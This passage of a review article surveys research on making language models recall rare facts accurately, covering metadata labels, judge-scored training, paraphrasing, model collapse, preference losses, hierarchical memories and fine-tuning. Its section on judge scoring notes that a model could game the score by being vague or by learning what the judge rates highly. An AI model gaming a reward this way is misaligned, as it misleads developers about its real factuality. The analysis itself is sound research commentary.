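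Later work has mostly confirmed the gain in efficiency. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other kinds of label also helped if they were detailed enough, but that combining two helpful kinds added nothing. Developers have since used labels to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the type, language, domain and source of each text before it to improve data efficiency and speed up convergence.

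Labels are more clearly connected to accuracy when sources disagree because they come from different places or times. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models on news and tested them on questions whose correct answer depends on the country. Keeping each article's source during training gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of naming the place in the question, and the web address probably carried most of the information. The paper suggests that publication dates could similarly help a model answer "Who is the president?" However, few web pages have a machine-readable date. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on text from different periods, then switches off the parts trained on text from after the question's date. Neither approach helps when two pages from the same country and year give different birth dates for an actor.

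### Scoring what the model writes

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to improve a model's factuality during pretraining with help from a stronger model. They split each document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow it. The model in training writes its own continuations of the opening. The stronger model can also rewrite the original continuation, and it then scores the candidates. Training raises the probability of the highest-scoring one and lowers that of the lowest-scoring one. Early on, the original or rewritten text usually scores highest, but the model's own continuations win more often as it improves.

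The factuality trial did not use the rewriter. It started from a finished Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, which wrote 16 continuations of each opening. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave each continuation 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one, and added a score for general quality.

The average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6, which the researchers report as a 36.2 percent relative gain. Ordinary further training on the same collection of web text raised the score to 44.0, so the gain over that fairer baseline is about 31 percent.

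| Test | Original model | Further ordinary training | Training with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore, biographies | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |

The FActScore result is a win rate against the original model, which scores 50 by definition, and the average mixes this win rate with ordinary accuracy. These figures therefore do not mean that the model made a third fewer false statements. GPT-OSS-120B also judged every test in the table except TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to write text that GPT-OSS-120B rates highly. The 5-point rise on TruthfulQA is more independent evidence, but it is much smaller than the rise on continuing web text. The MMLU score rose only from 26.4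 to 27.9 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent, so the model had gained little general knowledge.

The judge is told to assume that the human-written continuation is accurate, but it may also use its general knowledge, which should help against famous myths. For an obscure claim, the judge has only the page to go on, so a continuation that repeats the page's error passes, while a correct one looks like a contradiction.

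This kind of scoring also changes how a model should answer when pages conflict. Suppose again that 60 percent of pages date a bridge to 1931 and 40 percent to 1932, and that the judge checks each answer against whichever page it has. A model that gives each date as often as the pages do agrees with the judge's page 52 percent of the time, while one that always answers 1931 agrees 60 percent of the time. The score therefore favours always giving the majority answer, whereas ordinary pretraining favours a split. This makes the model more accurate if the majority is right, but makes it repeat the error more often if the majority is wrong.

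A continuation with no checkable claims also counts as free of hallucination, so a model could raise its factuality score by being vague. The quality score may limit this, but the factuality average does not show how many facts the model stated.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 16 continuations in pairs takes 120 comparisons for each passage. Over the 2,000 training steps, a large model makes about 61 million comparisons for 66 million tokens of web text, or nearly one per token. A version that compared every continuation with a single one needed less computation but did worse. Developers train on trillions of tokens, so they could apply the full procedure only to a tiny part of a corpus. Tan and colleagues did train models from scratch, but they optimised those models for safety, and they found in other runs that this does not also improve factuality.

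### Restating facts in other words

Rare facts need more mentions in the training data, which developers can add by repeating or rewriting the pages that state them. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing raised the share of simple biographical facts that a model memorised from 9.7 to 96.6 percent.

Their own trial used harder material, a set of 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the OLMo 2 models' training data ends. An OpenAI model rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The researchers resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model and gave it the same number of tokens about the documents in every condition.

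| Text about the documents | Stated facts, multiple choice | Inferences from the facts, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 percent | 41.3 percent |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2 percent | 42.1 percent |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 percent | 41.7 percent |
| Originals, paraphrases and restatements | 40.3 percent | 49.2 percent |
| Restatements only | 42.3 percent | 50.9 percent |

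Explaining a fact in a new context taught the model more than rewording the same sentence, even though the restatements contained the tested phrases less often than the originals. The advantage grew with model size and was almost absent at 1 billion parameters. The benefit remained when a weaker model wrote the restatements.

The gains are modest for the effort. A 100-step run with the 7-billion-parameter model used 41 million tokens of text about at most 36 documents, or more than a million tokens per document, and the model still got most questions about stated facts wrong. Training on restatements alone also made the exact wording of the originals less probable than training on repeated copies of them did. Names and numbers must be reproduced exactly, so a developer should keep the originals in the training mixture.

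Developers more often change the proportions of existing sources than write new text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, isolates the effect of a new data mixture by comparing otherwise identical models, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. With the new data, the average score on four Russian tests of factual knowledge rose from 55.3 to 60.1 percent. Changes to the model's design and training settings together added only another 2.2 points. This is good evidence that the choice of text matters for recall, but the whole mixture was replaced at once, so the comparison doesn't show which sources a developer should favour.

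### What rewriting can lose

A rewriter can introduce errors, and these matter most for facts that appear on few pages. If it changes one fact in 50 at random, a fact stated on 100 pages will still be right on about 98 of them, and the model will probably answer correctly. A fact stated on only one page has a 1 in 50 chance of being changed, which would leave only the false version in the corpus.

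The changes may also be systematic. Language models tend to replace an unusual answer with a common one, and a single model rewriting all the text could make the same replacement on every page. The rewritten text would then repeat one mistake, which would be more harmful than the scattered human mistakes it replaced.

A rewriter trained to leave good text alone still does not copy it perfectly. Tan and colleagues rewarded their rewriter for reproducing safe passages exactly, and its copies came to share 98 percent of their tokens with the originals. The other 2 percent is two or three tokens in a 128-token passage, and changing one token can change a year.

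Repeated training on generated text can also make rare facts disappear. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that in model collapse, the rare parts of the original text vanish first. Chance alone can cause this loss. If a model matches frequencies perfectly and writes a new corpus as large as the original for the next model to train on, a fact with one expected mention still has a 37 percent chance of getting none. Once the fact is missing, no later model in the chain can restore it.

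| Mentions in the original corpus | Chance that the fact is gone after one round | Chance that it is gone after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 percent | 73 percent |
| 3 | 5 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 | Less than 0.01 percent | 4 percent |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Real models would lose rare facts faster than this ideal model, because they recall them less well. Unlike a model that writes from memory, a rewriter is given the original page, so it can copy a fact it never learned.

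Other researchers replied in 2024 that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add generated text to it. The calculation supports them, because a fact on a page that stays in the corpus always keeps at least one mention. But a fact mentioned once is still mentioned only once as the corpus grows, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this dilution makes the fact harder for a model to store.

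Using a judge to select continuations is another safeguard. In one of the safety runs, Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own continuations without a judge. The model began producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, and its win rate for quality fell from 50 percent to 2 percent or less. When a judge chose among 16 continuations, the win rate rose to more than 70 percent.

### Lowering the probability of likely errors

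A model may have stored a rare fact but rank more common answers above it. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, only 29th. PretrainRL, the method of Liu and colleagues, tries to push down the answers at the top of such lists. The researchers first collect the wrong answers that a model most often gives to each type of question. They then pair the true answer to each question with several of these and train the model with the loss

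$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P_0(\text{true})}-\log\frac{P(\text{false})}{P_0(\text{false})}\right]\right).$$

Here $P_0$ is an answer's probability before this training, $P$ is its current probability, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the true answer's probability rises relative to the false one's.

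This loss can fall without the true answer becoming more probable. If the true answer starts at a probability of 0.001 and the false one at 0.5, cutting the false one to 0.005 lowers the loss as much as multiplying the true one by 100. The freed probability can then go to another false answer. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary pretraining loss on the true answer. The table gives accuracy on PopQA.

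| Model | Before | Ordinary training on the true answers | Paired loss alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |

Lowering the probability of falsehoods made answers worse when the researchers used this method alone. It helped when combined with ordinary training on the true answers, but for the two Qwen models, the ordinary training accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement.

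The researchers also appear to have tested the models on the same questions they had trained them on, with each question repeated three times. The results therefore show how well the method inserts answers that the developer already has. Even so, the smallest model got more than 60 percent of the questions wrong. The method could correct a known list of errors, but someone has to supply the true answer to every question, which is difficult for the long tail.

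Training also had side effects on the 4-billion-parameter model. Its MMLU score hardly changed, but its accuracy fell from 71.8 to 66.1 percent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 percent on school mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues describe this as no noticeable decline overall, which seems too favourable given the loss of almost 6 points on BBH.

### Separate storage for rare facts

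In an ordinary model, text on every subject adjusts the same parameters, so training on one subject can overwrite rare facts about another. In the Apple study *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) give each subject some parameters of its own. They sorted 3.2 billion web pages into 16 groups by similarity, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued until there were four levels of groups. Each group has its own block of parameters, called a memory. When the model reads a page or a question, software finds the matching groups and loads their memories into a smaller main model. Training updates the main model on every page but updates each memory only on pages from its group.

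In the most striking result, memories raised the accuracy of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 17 to 83 percent on the atomic numbers of the fifth of chemical elements that the training corpus mentions least. That group has only about 24 elements, so the model went from roughly 4 correct answers to 20. An ordinary Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on different data, already got 97 percent of all elements right, and adding memories to it changed nothing. Atomic numbers are evidently not rare enough to need separate storage if the training data are good.

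Across seven tests that require specific knowledge, the average score rose from 49.7 to 54.9 percent. Using one general-purpose memory for every question gave 51.3 percent, so some of the gain came from further training and a larger model, and choosing the memory by subject added the other 3.6 points.

Loading and using a memory added only about 5 percent to the time for a 40-token answer, but the full set of memories has 21 billion parameters and takes up 42 gigabytes of storage. In a comparison without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 52.4 percent on the same tests with memories, 49.2 percent when it retrieved Wikipedia text instead, and 46.9 percent with neither. The retrieval system was basic, and a smaller model did best with both memories and retrieval.

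Memories do not add facts that the corpus lacks, and their training does not favour true statements. If separate storage protects a rare fact from being overwritten, it probably protects a rare falsehood equally well. The method looks most useful for subjects with few but reliable sources.

### Fine-tuning on facts that a model knows

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example questions and answers. Choosing accurate answers on as many subjects as possible can backfire. According to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that training on correct but unfamiliar facts can make a model less factual.

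*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains how finetuning on unfamiliar facts can lead a model to make up answers. A model that has not stored the fact in an example cannot predict the particular answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions generally look like. When users later ask about something unfamiliar to the model, it produces an answer of that kind, such as a plausible name.

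To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on three versions of the same trivia questions. When trained on the correct answer to every question, the model gave false answers more often as test questions became less familiar. When the training answer to unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", it declined more often instead. The third version used "I don't know" equally often but on random questions, and the model then declined familiar questions about as often as unfamiliar ones. The effect therefore depended on whether the refusals matched the gaps in the model's knowledge, not just on how many there were.

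*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* extends this to longer answers. The researchers had three models of about 7 billion parameters each write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They split each text into separate claims, removed the doubtful ones, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. One filter kept only claims that a Wikipedia article supports. The other used a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table gives the results for one of the models, Mistral 7B, when writing biographies of new people.

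| Fine-tuning text | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| The model's own text, random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own text, selected by its internal activity | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

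Training on the model's own text, selected by its internal activity, gave better results than training on externally verified text, although the model's text contained more errors. This fits well with the explanation by Kang and colleagues, because such text rarely trains the model to state something it has not stored. For plot summaries written by a Llama 2 model, however, selecting by internal activity and checking against Wikipedia worked almost equally well.

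Much of the improvement came from shorter answers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did little better than fine-tuning on a random selection of the model's own claims, so shorter answers probably explain most of its benefit. The table implies that Mistral made about 18 supported and 44 unsupported claims per request before fine-tuning, and about 6 supported and 2 unsupported with the best method. Most users would accept that tradeoff for a medical question, but someone who wants a full biography would lose two thirds of the supported claims.

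The method still needs some verified text to train the classifier. The researchers used claims about 250 people, which they had checked against Wikipedia. The method also can't correct errors a model learned from false training text. If most pages repeated the same wrong birthplace, the model's internal activity may mark that claim as true, and fine-tuning would then reinforce the error.
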